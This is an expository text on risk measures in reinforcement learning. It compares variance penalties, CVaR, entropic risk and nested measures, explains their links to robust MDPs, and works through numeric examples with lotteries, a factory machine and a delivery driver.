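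An objective that subtracts λ times the variance from the mean can give a lottery ticket a lower score when its prize is larger. If a ticket has an even chance of paying x or nothing, and λ is 1/4, its score is x/2 − x²/16. The score is highest at a prize of 4 and negative above 8, even though the ticket can't lose money. A smaller λ only raises the prize at which the score becomes negative, which is 2/λ. Penalising the standard deviation instead can also give such a ticket a negative score. A one-in-ten chance of winning 10 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so subtracting half the standard deviation gives −0.5.

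Variance penalises a return far above the mean as much as one equally far below it. That is correct in some applications. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface, where the finished components should be alike and too much material is also a fault. Tamar and colleagues also defend variance by arguing that people seem to understand how to use it. But variance is a poor guide for an agent that simply wants more reward, because penalising it can make the agent refuse a free lottery ticket, since the chance of winning increases the variance.

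### Two replacements

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5 the ticket scores 0, because the worst half of its outcomes all pay 0. The worst 80% consists of that half plus another 30 percentage points in which it pays 10, so at α = 0.8 the score is 0.3 × 10 / 0.8 = 3.75. At α = 1 it is the mean, 5. The ticket never scores less than the certain 0. The general formula, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give it for rewards, is

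CVaR = max over z of z − (1/α) × E[max(z − G, 0)].

The number z acts as a target, and the formula penalises only returns below it. The best z is the value at risk (VaR), roughly the return that the agent achieves or exceeds with probability 1 − α.

VaR is itself a risk measure, but it does not measure how bad the returns below it are. Petrik plots two distributions that both have a VaR of −8.2 at level 0.2, although one has a far worse tail. Petrik also warns against computing CVaR by averaging every outcome at or below the VaR, because this gives the wrong answer when outcomes are discrete. For the ticket at α = 0.8, the VaR is 10, so this method averages every outcome and gives 5 instead of 3.75.

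The other replacement is entropic risk,

−(1/β) × log E[exp(−βG)].

The exponential gives low returns much more weight than high ones, and a larger β strengthens the effect. For small β, entropic risk is close to E[G] − (β/2) × Var[G]. *Replay For Safety* (2021) gives this expansion with the opposite sign for β. So β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.25, the value at which the ticket was rejected. But the ticket's entropic risk at β = 0.5 is 1.37, so under that objective it is accepted. The two scores differ because the approximation leaves out terms that keep entropic risk from falling below the worst outcome.

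The table compares the measures by the properties researchers usually want. The entries for VaR, CVaR and entropic risk come from Petrik, and those for variance follow from its definition.

| Property | Mean − λ × variance | VaR | CVaR | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: a return that is never lower never scores lower | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation invariance: adding 3 to every outcome adds 3 to the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
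| Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concavity: blending two returns scores at least the blend of their scores | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence: all of the above | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tower property: scoring in stages gives the same result as scoring at once | No | No | No | Yes |

CVaR is coherent, and banking regulators have adopted it as a standard. Entropic risk is not coherent, because its degree of risk aversion depends on the unit used to measure rewards. With β = 0.5, the ticket is worth 1.37 dollars if its prize is written in dollars, but only 1.39 cents if the prize is written as 1,000 cents. Users therefore have to choose β again whenever the scale of the rewards changes. Petrik considers entropic risk often impractical for this reason and because β is hard to interpret. However, entropic risk has the tower property,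 which CVaR lacks and which is decisive for planning.

### The worst outcome is not the worst model

As α approaches 0 or β grows without limit, both measures approach the worst single return that the policy can produce. Heger proposed a learning method for this extreme case in 1994. *SQT* (2024) states its update rule for costs. Converted to rewards, it is

Q(s, a) ← min(Q(s, a), r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)),

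where Q(s, a) estimates the worst return that can follow action a in state s. The estimates start high, and each observed transition can only lower them. No probability appears in the rule, so an accident that happens once in a million steps has the same effect, once the agent has seen it, as one that happens every day. *Replay For Safety* cites earlier findings that this can be pessimistic enough to do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a milder criterion, which, as *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains, ignores extremely rare outcomes.

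*SQT* introduces Heger's method with a malicious adversary who might take control in the next state, and calls the resulting policy robust. But the adversary implicit in Heger's rule chooses the outcome, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP chooses how likely each outcome is. For example, the factory machine from the previous section may break after one step at either setting, so the worst return is 10 for running it hard and 7 for running it gently. An agent that maximises the worst return therefore runs the machine hard, even if it would break nine times in ten, whereas the robust agent runs it gently.

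The two criteria coincide when the uncertainty set is large enough to cause the worst-path problem described earlier. Coraluppi and Marcus connected entropic risk to the worst-outcome criterion in 1999, according to the overview *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023).

### Scoring once or at every step

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the whole return. Nested risk applies it again at every step:

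CVaR[r₀ + γ CVaR[r₁ + γ CVaR[r₂ + …]]].

This makes no difference for expected return, since an average of averages is the overall average, but it does for CVaR. Suppose heads on a coin toss pays 1,000 and ends the run. On tails, the agent chooses between a certain 40 and another toss, which pays 0 or 100.

Under static CVaR at level 0.5, the worst half of all outcomes are those that follow tails, so the score is their plain average. This is 40 for the certain payment and 50 for the second toss, so the best plan is to toss again. But if tails comes up and the agent applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the remaining outcomes, the second toss scores 0 and the certain payment still scores 40, so the agent takes the payment. This reversal, called time inconsistency, happens even though the original plan already allowed for tails.

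Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define time consistency, the property that static CVaR lacks. If two policies earn the same now and one scores at least as well as the other from the next step onward whatever happens, a time-consistent measure scores that policy at least as well today. Ruszczyński had earlier proved that, under a few mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form. In the example, an agent that optimises nested CVaR chooses the certain 40 both before and after the first toss.

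Nested measures have a Bellman equation, with the risk measure in place of the average, but they have two drawbacks. First, their caution compounds over steps. If every step is a fair coin toss, nested CVaR at level 0.5 counts only the loss at each one, so over ten tosses it scores a policy by a run of ten losses, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Second, the score depends on when uncertainty resolves. The plan to toss again returns 0 with probability 0.25, 100 with probability 0.25 and 1,000 with probability 0.5. Nested CVaR scores it at 0, but the score would be 50 if a single draw decided among the same returns with the same probabilities. This makes a nested score difficult to explain to a farmer or an investor.

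### Why entropic risk suits dynamic programming

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(−β × (past + future)) equals exp(−β × past) × exp(−β × future). Whatever the agent has already earned multiplies every remaining option by the same factor, and cannot change which one is best. An agent with 1,000 in hand and one with nothing therefore make the same choices, and neither has to remember its past rewards. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is

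V(s) = max over a of −(1/β) × log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(−β[r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]), summing over s′.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives the equivalent recursion for a fixed policy, with the opposite sign convention, and traces the theory to Howard and Matheson (1972). A policy that solves the equation is also optimal for every later part of the problem. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that this is not generally true of other risk measures. According to Petrik, entropic risk (including its limits, the mean and the minimum) is the only risk measure that has the tower property, is translation invariant, and depends only on the distribution of the return.

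Entropic risk depends on scale, so discounting a future reward by a factor γ also reduces the caution applied to it. The correct Bellman equation uses β at the first step, βγ at the next and βγ² after that, so the optimal policy becomes less cautious over time. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the effective β falls to about 0.01 after 22 steps. An agent offered the lottery ticket today values it at 3.80 and prefers a certain 4. If the same choice lies 22 steps ahead, the agent values the ticket at about 4.88 in that day's terms and plans to take it over the 4. But if the agent starts again with β = 0.1 on that day, it will refuse the ticket. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) describes entropic risk as time-consistent only without discounting.

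Applying entropic risk afresh at every step keeps β constant and guarantees that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) uses this objective for that guarantee, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses it to learn from a fixed set of past data. With discounting, however, the objective is a nested measure and no longer the entropic risk of the total return.

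Entropic risk can also be used to optimise entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent static measure. EVaR at level α is the largest value, over all β, of the entropic risk plus log(α)/β, so a planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of β and keep the best result. Petrik compares this method with others on five test problems. In one inventory problem it scored 67.4, against 40.6 for a policy that ignored risk and 0 for one that optimised nested CVaR. The nested CVaR policy scored below the policy that ignored risk on all five problems. Because the comparison tests methods for static EVaR, it provides little evidence of how well nested CVaR meets its own objective, but it shows that nested CVaR can be a very poor substitute for a static measure.

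### How published methods for static CVaR went wrong

Static CVaR can be optimised reliably with a method similar to Xia and Yu's for variance. For a fixed z, the CVaR formula is the expectation of a function of the final return, so dynamic programming works if the state includes the accumulated reward. The planner then searches for the best z. Bäuerle and Ott published this approach in 2011, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also solves problems with static risk measures by enlarging the state. The enlarged state space can be huge because the accumulated reward can take a huge number of values.

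In 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed tracking a running risk level instead. This level is always between 0 and 1, so a modest grid can cover the range, and a single calculation was supposed to give the best policy for every α. Many later papers built on the method, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can give the wrong answer however fine the grid.

The method uses an equivalent description of CVaR in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. The adversary first sets the weight of each next state. A state with more weight gets a higher risk level, because a larger share of its outcomes falls in the bad tail. The program then picks the best action for each state and risk level.

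In the counterexample, a run starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State B gives a reward of 10. The only decision is in state A, where the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of all outcomes are 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, which averages −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the program returns 4.

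The 4 arises because the program lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has chosen w, the weight on state A. With these numbers, w is also the risk level in that state. The certain 0 gives a total of 10(1 − w), and the gamble gives 90w − 50 once w is at least 0.4. The program picks the better action for each w, which is the certain 0 when w is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is above. The adversary's best choice is therefore w = 0.6, where both actions give 4. Because they tie there, the program also doesn't rule out the gamble. A real agent has to choose before the adversary does. If it chooses the certain 0, the adversary sets w to 1 and the total is 0. If it chooses the gamble, the adversary sets w to 0.4 and the total is −14.

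Hau and colleagues conclude that several published optimality claims are false, and that the error affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. The calculation is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, where the agent has no choices to make, and methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected. A similar decomposition also works for VaR, because its formula maximises over both risk levels and actions, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter.

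In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) looked for the cause of the failure in how the program evaluates its own policies. These policies choose actions based on the running risk level. In the counterexample, the policy takes the certain 0 in state A at low levels and gambles at high ones. The true CVaR of taking the certain 0 comes from putting all the weight on state A, but this raises the level there to 1, where the policy gambles. No risk level is consistent with both the weights and the action, so the program never considers the weights that give the true CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that the value the program computes for a policy is never below its true CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when a consistent set of levels exists.

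Godbout and Durand also show that no algorithm can find a single policy that is optimal for every α. In a version of the example with a third action, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state A with a running risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each α.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a new recursion by Kim and Min that tracks the probability of ending in the bad tail and the value of the return there. It also discusses distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of returns rather than just the mean, and cites Lim and Malik's (2022) finding that several risk-sensitive algorithms of this kind learn policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

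## When do robustness and risk aversion give the same policy?

Many risk measures equal the worst expected return over a particular set of models. An agent that maximises one of these measures follows the same policy as a robust agent that uses that set as its uncertainty set, even though only the robust agent allows for errors in its model.

### CVaR as a worst case

A lottery pays 2 or 16 with equal chance, so its mean is 9. Suppose an adversary can change the two probabilities but can at most double each. The adversary can then raise the probability of the lower payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the worst mean is 2. The lottery's CVaR at level 0.5 is also 2, because the worst half of its outcomes all pay 2.

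At α = 0.8 the limit is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the payoff of 2 can have a probability of at most 0.625. The worst mean is then 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 16 = 7.25, which is also the average of the worst 80% of outcomes. In general,

CVaR at level α = min over q of Σ q(x) × x, with q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every outcome x,

where p gives the nominal probabilities and q the adversary's. An average over the worst fraction α counts each outcome in the tail at 1/α times its nominal probability and ignores the rest. The adversary does the same thing. It gives the worst outcome as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1.

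Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) state in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* that a risk measure satisfying a mild continuity condition is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expectation over some set of distributions. This form is called the measure's dual representation. It is easy to check that a worst expectation is coherent. Adding 3 to every outcome adds 3 to the worst expectation, doubling every outcome doubles it, and raising an outcome cannot lower it. If the agent blends two returns, the adversary has to use one distribution for both, so the blend scores at least as well as the same blend of the separate scores.

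The variance penalty is not coherent, and no adversary could produce its scores. For example, the free ticket in the previous section paid 0 or 10 and scored −1.25, but its mean payout is at least 0 whatever probabilities the adversary chooses.

### Entropic risk as a penalised worst case

Entropic risk is not coherent either, but it has a similar representation. The adversary may now choose any probabilities for the outcomes that the nominal model allows, and a penalty rises as they move away from the nominal ones:

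−(1/β) × log E[exp(−βG)] = min over q of { E_q[G] + (1/β) × KL(q‖p) }.

Here E_q is the mean under the adversary's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. The adversary minimizes the total, so the penalty discourages large changes to the probabilities.

With β = 0.1 the lottery's entropic risk is about 6.73. The adversary's probabilities are found by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−0.1 × payoff) and rescaling so that they sum to 1, which gives about 0.80 for the payoff of 2 and 0.20 for 16. Under these probabilities the mean is 4.77 and the divergence is 0.196. The penalty is ten times the divergence, or 1.96. Adding the penalty to the mean gives 6.73, which matches the entropic risk. Shifting still more weight to the payoff of 2 would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the mean.

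Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) state the general theorem in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* and credit it to Föllmer and Schied. Any risk measure that is monotone, translation invariant and concave equals the minimum, over probability distributions, of the expected return plus a penalty that depends on the distribution. Coherent risk measures are the case where the penalty is zero for distributions in a given set and infinite for all others.

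A fixed limit and a penalty can lead to the same weights but different scores. If the adversary may choose any distribution with a divergence of at most 0.196, it again picks 0.80 and 0.20, but the score is 4.77 because no penalty is added. That score is the lottery's entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level 0.82, since the worst case over a KL set of radius log(1/α) equals the EVaR at level α.

Multiplying both payoffs by ten leaves the weights unchanged under the fixed limit, and the score rises tenfold to 47.7. Under the penalty, the adversary gains ten times as much from each shift in probability, but the penalty for that shift stays the same. The adversary therefore puts nearly all the weight on the payoff of 20, and the score is 26.9. β is hard to choose because its effect depends on the unit of reward.

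### From one lottery to many steps

Osogami (2012) extended these results to MDPs in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*. Osogami calls two problems equivalent if they have the same states and the same best action in every state, whatever the values of their parameters.

One of its theorems concerns nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step. The Bellman equation for that objective is

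V(s) = max over a of CVaR[r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

Replacing CVaR with its worst-case form gives

V(s) = max over a of min over p of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) × V(s′) }, with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α.

This is the robust Bellman equation from the section on robust MDPs. The set is rectangular because the limit applies separately to each state and action. Since the two problems have the same equation, they have the same values and optimal policies. Osogami proves this for a finite number of steps without discounting, and Bäuerle and Glauner also cover discounted problems with infinitely many steps.

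For example, the factory machine from earlier breaks with probability 0.1 when run hard, and the robust factory allowed for any probability from 0 to 0.2. CVaR at level 0.5 allows any break probability up to twice 0.1, which is the same range. Suppose a second factory is certain that the probability is 0.1, but scores hard running by nested CVaR at level 0.5 and gentle running by its mean. It solves the same equation as the robust factory, gets the same value of 48.3, and also runs the machine gently.

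Osogami notes that α may differ between states and actions, as it must in this example. The robust factory had a reason to use different levels for the two settings, since the gentle one was well understood. A risk-averse factory would probably use one level for both. If that level is 0.5, the gentle setting's break probability also doubles, from 0.05 to 0.1, and the values become 36.8 for gentle running and 35.7 for hard running. Gentle running is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin.

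Matching robustness with risk aversion is more complicated when the reward is random and its distribution is also uncertain. Suppose a step pays 2 or 16 with equal probability and then leads, independently, to a state worth 2 or 16 with equal probability. Applying CVaR at level 0.5 once to the sum gives 11, the average of 4 and 18. An adversary that can double probabilities in both distributions makes the reward and the next state's value both 2, for a total of 4. To match this adversary, the risk-averse agent has to apply CVaR first to the reward, and then to the sum of that result and the next state's value.

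Osogami also extends the theorem beyond CVaR, because with a single α, giving more weight to rare bad outcomes means ignoring more of the good ones. If an accident has a nominal probability of 1%, CVaR at level 0.5 can raise that probability only to 2%. CVaR at level 0.1 can raise it to 10%, but ignores the best 90% of outcomes. An equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at level 0.1 can raise it to 5.5% and still gives the best outcomes half their nominal weight. Such weighted averages of CVaRs are coherent, and each has an equivalent robust MDP.

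The paper uses two conventions for CVaR. One formula averages the worst fraction 1 − α of outcomes, but the limit of 1/α corresponds to averaging the worst fraction α. At α = 0.8, the lottery would score 2 under the first convention and 7.25 under the second. The theorem as stated here uses only the second.

### Exponential utility over many steps

The other main result in Osogami's paper concerns agents that maximise the expected value of −exp(−βG), a standard objective called exponential utility. It ranks policies in the same order as entropic risk. Without discounting, and with a fixed number of steps, it is equivalent to the robust problem

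max over π of min over p of E_p[ Σ r_t + (1/β) × Σ KL(p(· | s_t, a_t) ‖ P(· | s_t, a_t)) ],

where both sums run over the steps. The adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, and each change adds its own penalty.

The penalty splits across steps because the divergence between two distributions over whole runs equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. If the agent plays the lottery twice, the adversary uses weights of 0.80 and 0.20 both times. The mean is 9.54, the penalties add 3.92, and the total of 13.45 is twice the score of one lottery. An adversary that reweights whole runs can do no better than one that reweights each step, which is the tower property of entropic risk expressed in terms of the adversary.

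Osogami's paper, which writes β as γ, gives the coefficient on the divergence as β instead of 1/β. Zhang and colleagues give it correctly. At β = 0.1, using the printed formula would give the lottery a value of 2.07 instead of 6.73. A larger β would also make the agent less cautious, when it should make the agent more cautious.

Discounting complicates this equivalence. The formula for a single lottery applies to any random return, including a discounted one, but the resulting robust problem discounts the rewards and not the penalties for changing the model. The penalties therefore grow relative to the rewards at later steps, and the agent becomes less cautious, as the previous section described. Zhang and colleagues study a robust problem that discounts both. They point out that it is not the same as exponential utility, and consider it unclear whether exponential utility has a similar robust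 interpretation in discounted problems with an infinite horizon.

### One budget for the whole run

Static CVaR, which is applied once to the whole return, also has a robust equivalent, but with a weaker adversary. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that static CVaR equals the worst expected return when the adversary has a single budget for model errors across all steps. The adversary can multiply transition probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path must not exceed 1/α.

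The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. At α = 0.5, the adversary in nested CVaR can double a probability at each step. Over ten steps it can therefore multiply a path's probability by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas the adversary in static CVaR can multiply it by at most 2. The table shows the effect on ten consecutive plays of the lottery.

| Objective | What the adversary may do | Score for ten lotteries |
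|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | 90 |
| Static CVaR at 0.5 | Multiply a path's probability by up to 2 | 72.8 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | Anything the nominal model allows, with a penalty of 10 × KL | 67.3 |
| Nested CVaR at 0.5 | Multiply a probability by up to 2 at every step | 20 |

The nested score is so low because its caution compounds over steps, as the previous section described. For this reason, Chow and colleagues call the uncertainty set in Osogami's theorem very conservative.

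The adversary with one budget has to spread its changes over the run. If it treats tied paths alike, it raises the probability of a 2 on the first draw from 0.5 to only about 0.62. If the draw is a 2, it has used part of its budget and can multiply the probability of any later sequence by at most 1.6. If the draw is a 16, whose probability it lowered, it can multiply by up to 2.65. Its options therefore depend on the past, so the set is not rectangular in the original states. A Bellman equation for this problem needs the remaining budget as an extra state variable. This variable is equivalent to the running risk level from the previous section, since the remaining multiplier is 1 divided by that level.

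For each fixed policy, static CVaR equals the worst expected return, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. Hau and colleagues' counterexample does not contradict this, because it concerns the search for a policy.

A single budget is less pessimistic, but it gives little protection against an error that persists. Suppose the lottery's true chance of paying 2 is 70% on every draw, not the nominal 50%. The mean over ten draws is then 62, well below the 72.8 that static CVaR seemed to guarantee. This model is far outside the budget because it makes a run of ten 2s about 29 times as likely as the nominal model does. Nested CVaR covers it easily because it allows for up to double the nominal probability on each draw.

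### When the worst model depends on the policy

In a nested problem, the adversary's best choice can differ from state to state. For a reservoir, the worst forecast may be heavy rain when the reservoir is full and drought when it is empty. The policy affects how often the reservoir is full, so it also affects which distributions over whole runs the adversary can produce. Bäuerle and Glauner show that nested coherent risk still equals the worst expected return over a set of distributions over runs, but this set generally depends on the policy. When it does, no single risk measure applied to the total return gives the nested score for every policy.

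They also give conditions under which the dependence disappears. The risk measure must be spectral, which means it averages outcomes with weights that never fall as the outcomes get worse, as CVaR does. The problem must also be monotone, so that a change for the worse in one step never helps later. Under these and some technical conditions, maximising the nested measure is the same as maximising one coherent risk measure of the total return. That measure is generally an unfamiliar one, not static CVaR.

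Their companion paper, *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020), includes an example with a wind turbine and a battery. "Distributionally robust" here means robust to uncertainty about the distribution of random disturbances, such as the wind. Before each period, the owner announces how much energy to deliver. Surplus energy goes into the battery, and the owner pays a penalty for any shortfall that the battery cannot cover. Less wind never helps the owner, regardless of the battery level or the amount announced. If one distribution in the set has the least wind, meaning that it gives the lowest probability of exceeding each output level, the adversary always picks it, and the robust problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic wind forecast.

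In both papers, the adversary controls only the disturbances, which are independent between steps under the nominal model, and the agent is assumed to know exactly how the system responds to them. That assumption is reasonable for a battery, whose behaviour engineers can measure, but less reasonable for a pest whose response to a pesticide is the main unknown.

### Soft robust MDPs

An uncertainty set can also depend on the policy when the agent chooses its actions at random. Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 2, another always leads to a state worth 16, and the agent picks between them with a fair coin. Ruszczyński's Markov risk measure, a standard nested measure, applies CVaR to the combined distribution of next states, which gives a score of 2 at level 0.5. In the equivalent robust problem, the adversary can reweight the agent's coin toss, so the uncertainty set changes whenever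 the agent changes the coin's odds. In a standard robust MDP, the uncertainty set describes the environment and does not depend on the policy.

Zhang and colleagues remove the dependence by applying the risk measure to each action separately and then taking the ordinary average over the agent's choice of action. Only the environment's randomness then counts as risk. In the example, each action's outcome is certain, so the score is (2 + 16)/2 = 9. The two definitions agree for policies that never randomise. The best achievable values also agree for measures such as CVaR, under which randomising does not help. They can differ for some other measures, including those that subtract a multiple of the average deviation from the mean.

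With this definition, every nested convex risk measure is equivalent to what Zhang and colleagues call a soft robust MDP:

max over π of min over p of E_p[ Σ γ^t × (r_t + γ × D(p_t, P)) ],

where p_t is the distribution that the adversary uses at step t, P is the nominal one, and D is the penalty from the dual representation. The adversary may choose any model, and D measures how far it has moved from the nominal one. If D is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, this is the standard robust MDP. If D is KL/β, it is entropic risk applied at every step. A penalty is useful when a designer doesn't have a specific set of plausible models in mind. The name needs some care, because "soft-robust" has several meanings in this literature, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*.

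Zhang and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps, reaches the global optimum in these problems if the gradients are exact and every policy visits every state. Huang and colleagues had shown earlier that Markov risk measures can lack the property behind this guarantee. But exact gradients are hard to obtain because they require averages over runs in the worst-case model, while the agent's data come from the nominal one.

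For learning from recorded data, Zhang and colleagues therefore use the risk-averse side of the equivalence. With the KL penalty, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) × log E[exp(−β × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))],

with the expectation taken under the nominal model. The minimum over models has disappeared, so the algorithm needs neither a search for the worst model nor an estimate of the transition probabilities. It learns the expectation inside the logarithm, because a sample average estimates an expectation without bias but the logarithm of a sample average does not estimate the logarithm without bias.

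The guarantee for this algorithm is weak unless β is well chosen. The bound on the number of samples contains the factor (exp(β/(1 − γ))/β)². At γ = 0.9, this factor is smallest at β = 0.1, where it is about 740, but it rises to nearly 500 million at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable or comes from their method of proof, but they cite a result in a similar setting that suggests it is unavoidable.

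### What the equivalence assumes

Each of these results pairs a risk measure with one particular uncertainty set or penalty. For nested CVaR, α and the nominal probabilities determine the whole set. If the nominal chance of a breakdown is 0.1, then α = 0.5 gives a range from 0 to 0.2, whether the factory has watched the machine for ten steps or ten million. A factory that builds its set from data gets this range only by coincidence. If the true probability is 0.3, the equivalence does not protect the factory, because 0.3 lies outside that range.

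The adversary in these problems also cannot create new outcomes. If an outcome has a nominal probability of zero, multiplying by 1/α leaves it at zero, however small α is. The KL penalty imposes the same restriction, and Bäuerle and Glauner build it into their definition of the uncertainty set. This restriction helps explain why optimising CVaR did not protect the driving agent described at the start.

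An L1 set lets the adversary move probability to states that the nominal model rules out. Suppose that under the nominal model an action always leads to a state worth 16, and that another state is worth 2. With an L1 set of radius 0.4, the adversary can move 0.2 of the probability to the worse state, which lowers the mean to 13.2. This worst-case mean still counts as a risk measure in Zhang and colleagues' framework, which allows any monotone, translation-invariant and concave function of the next states' values. But it doesn't measure risk in the nominal return, which is certain to be 16. CVaR and entropic risk both give that return a value of 16, for every α and β.

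## When do robustness and risk aversion give different policies?

Robust and risk-averse agents choose differently when the option with the doubtful model is not the one with the most variable outcome. Suppose a delivery driver has three routes. In the nominal model, the driver always gets across the bridge and receives a reward of 10, but there is little evidence for this, and the true probability of getting across could be as low as 0.8. A failed crossing gives a reward of −20. The ferry gives 2 or 16, depending on the queue, and years of records show that the two are equally likely. The road always gives 6.

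| Criterion | Bridge | Ferry | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, nominal model | 10 | 9 | 6 | Bridge |
| CVaR at 0.5, nominal model | 10 | 2 | 6 | Bridge |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance, nominal model | 10 | 4.1 | 6 | Bridge |
| Mean, worst model | 4 | 9 | 6 | Ferry |
| CVaR at 0.5, worst model | −2 | 2 | 6 | Road |

In the worst model, the bridge has a return of 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, for a mean of 4. The worst half of its outcomes combines a 20% chance of −20 with a 30% chance of 10, for an average of −2. Both of the ferry's possible returns are 7 away from its mean, so its variance is 49.

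The two risk-averse criteria rank the routes bridge, road, ferry, and the robust criterion ranks them in the reverse order. Only the criterion in the last row, which combines risk aversion and robustness, selects the road.

Making either driver more cautious doesn't change which route they choose. The bridge's return doesn't vary in the nominal model, so the bridge scores 10 at every CVaR level and every variance penalty, while the ferry never scores more than 9. If the robust driver allows for worse bridges, the bridge's score falls and the ferry's stays at 9.

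The reversal also occurs when a CVaR replaces the minimum. Benyamine and colleagues study agents that average the return within each model, then apply a risk measure to those averages. Suppose every success probability from 0.8 to 1 is equally likely, and such an agent also uses CVaR at level 0.5. The bridge's mean return then ranges from 4 to 10, and the worst half of that range averages 5.5. The ferry still scores 9 and the road 6, so the order is again ferry, road, bridge.

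### Why the bridge looks safe

The nominal model contains no failed crossings, so the risk-averse driver sees no risk to avoid, like the driving agent whose data contained no crashes. If ten crossings all succeed, the estimated success probability is 1, but this happens about 11% of the time even when the bridge fails one time in five.

A robust agent can make the same mistake if it uses a KL or χ² set, which cannot add outcomes that the nominal model rules out. For the bridge, such a set contains only the nominal model, however large the radius. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) deliberately uses χ² sets because they represent changes in how often the known outcomes occur. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) works around the restriction. Some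 earlier test problems contained states that the agent could never leave, where a KL or χ² adversary could not change anything, so the paper's own test problems give the nominal model a small probability of moving to another state.

The same repair is possible for the bridge, but the driver would have to use a large radius for the bridge and a small one for the ferry. If the bridge's nominal success probability is 0.999 instead of 1, a KL set needs a radius of at least 0.88 to include a success probability of 0.8, and a χ² set needs a radius of about 40. Such radii are far too large for the ferry. Once the KL radius reaches log 2, or about 0.69, the adversary can make the ferry pay 2 every time, which is the worst-path problem that Wang and colleagues identified.

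A driver who uses the original nominal model and one KL radius for all three routes ranks them much as a risk-averse driver does. At the radius of 0.196 from the previous section, the ferry scores 4.77, the road 6 and the bridge 10. This follows from the equivalence theorems, because the worst case over a KL set is itself a risk measure of the nominal return. The robust row of the table differs because its uncertainty set reflects how much the driver knows about each route.

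Wasserstein sets, like L1 sets, can include new outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls this the crucial advantage of the Wasserstein distance over divergences such as KL. But to use such a set, the agent has to know how bad the new outcomes are. The driver was told that a failed crossing has a reward of −20. An agent that trains in a simulator where the bridge never fails will not learn this, or what to do after a failure.

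Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this problem support shift, meaning that the real environment can reach states that the training environment never or almost never reaches. They study total-variation sets and agents that learn only by acting in the training environment. They show that for every learning algorithm, there is a problem on which its total shortfall from the best robust policy grows in proportion to the number of training runs. More training doesn't help because the agent rarely or never visits the states that matter.

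They also prove that efficient learning is possible if the lowest robust value is known to be zero, for example when every failure ends the run with no reward. The agent then doesn't need to visit the failure states to know their value. Sets that limit the ratio between the true and nominal probabilities avoid support shift but, like CVaR's set, they exclude the bridge's failures.

### Why the ferry looks safe

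The robust driver takes the ferry because its mean is 9 in every plausible model. If the ferry's outcome were −91 or 109 with equal probability, its mean would still be 9 and the robust driver would still take it.

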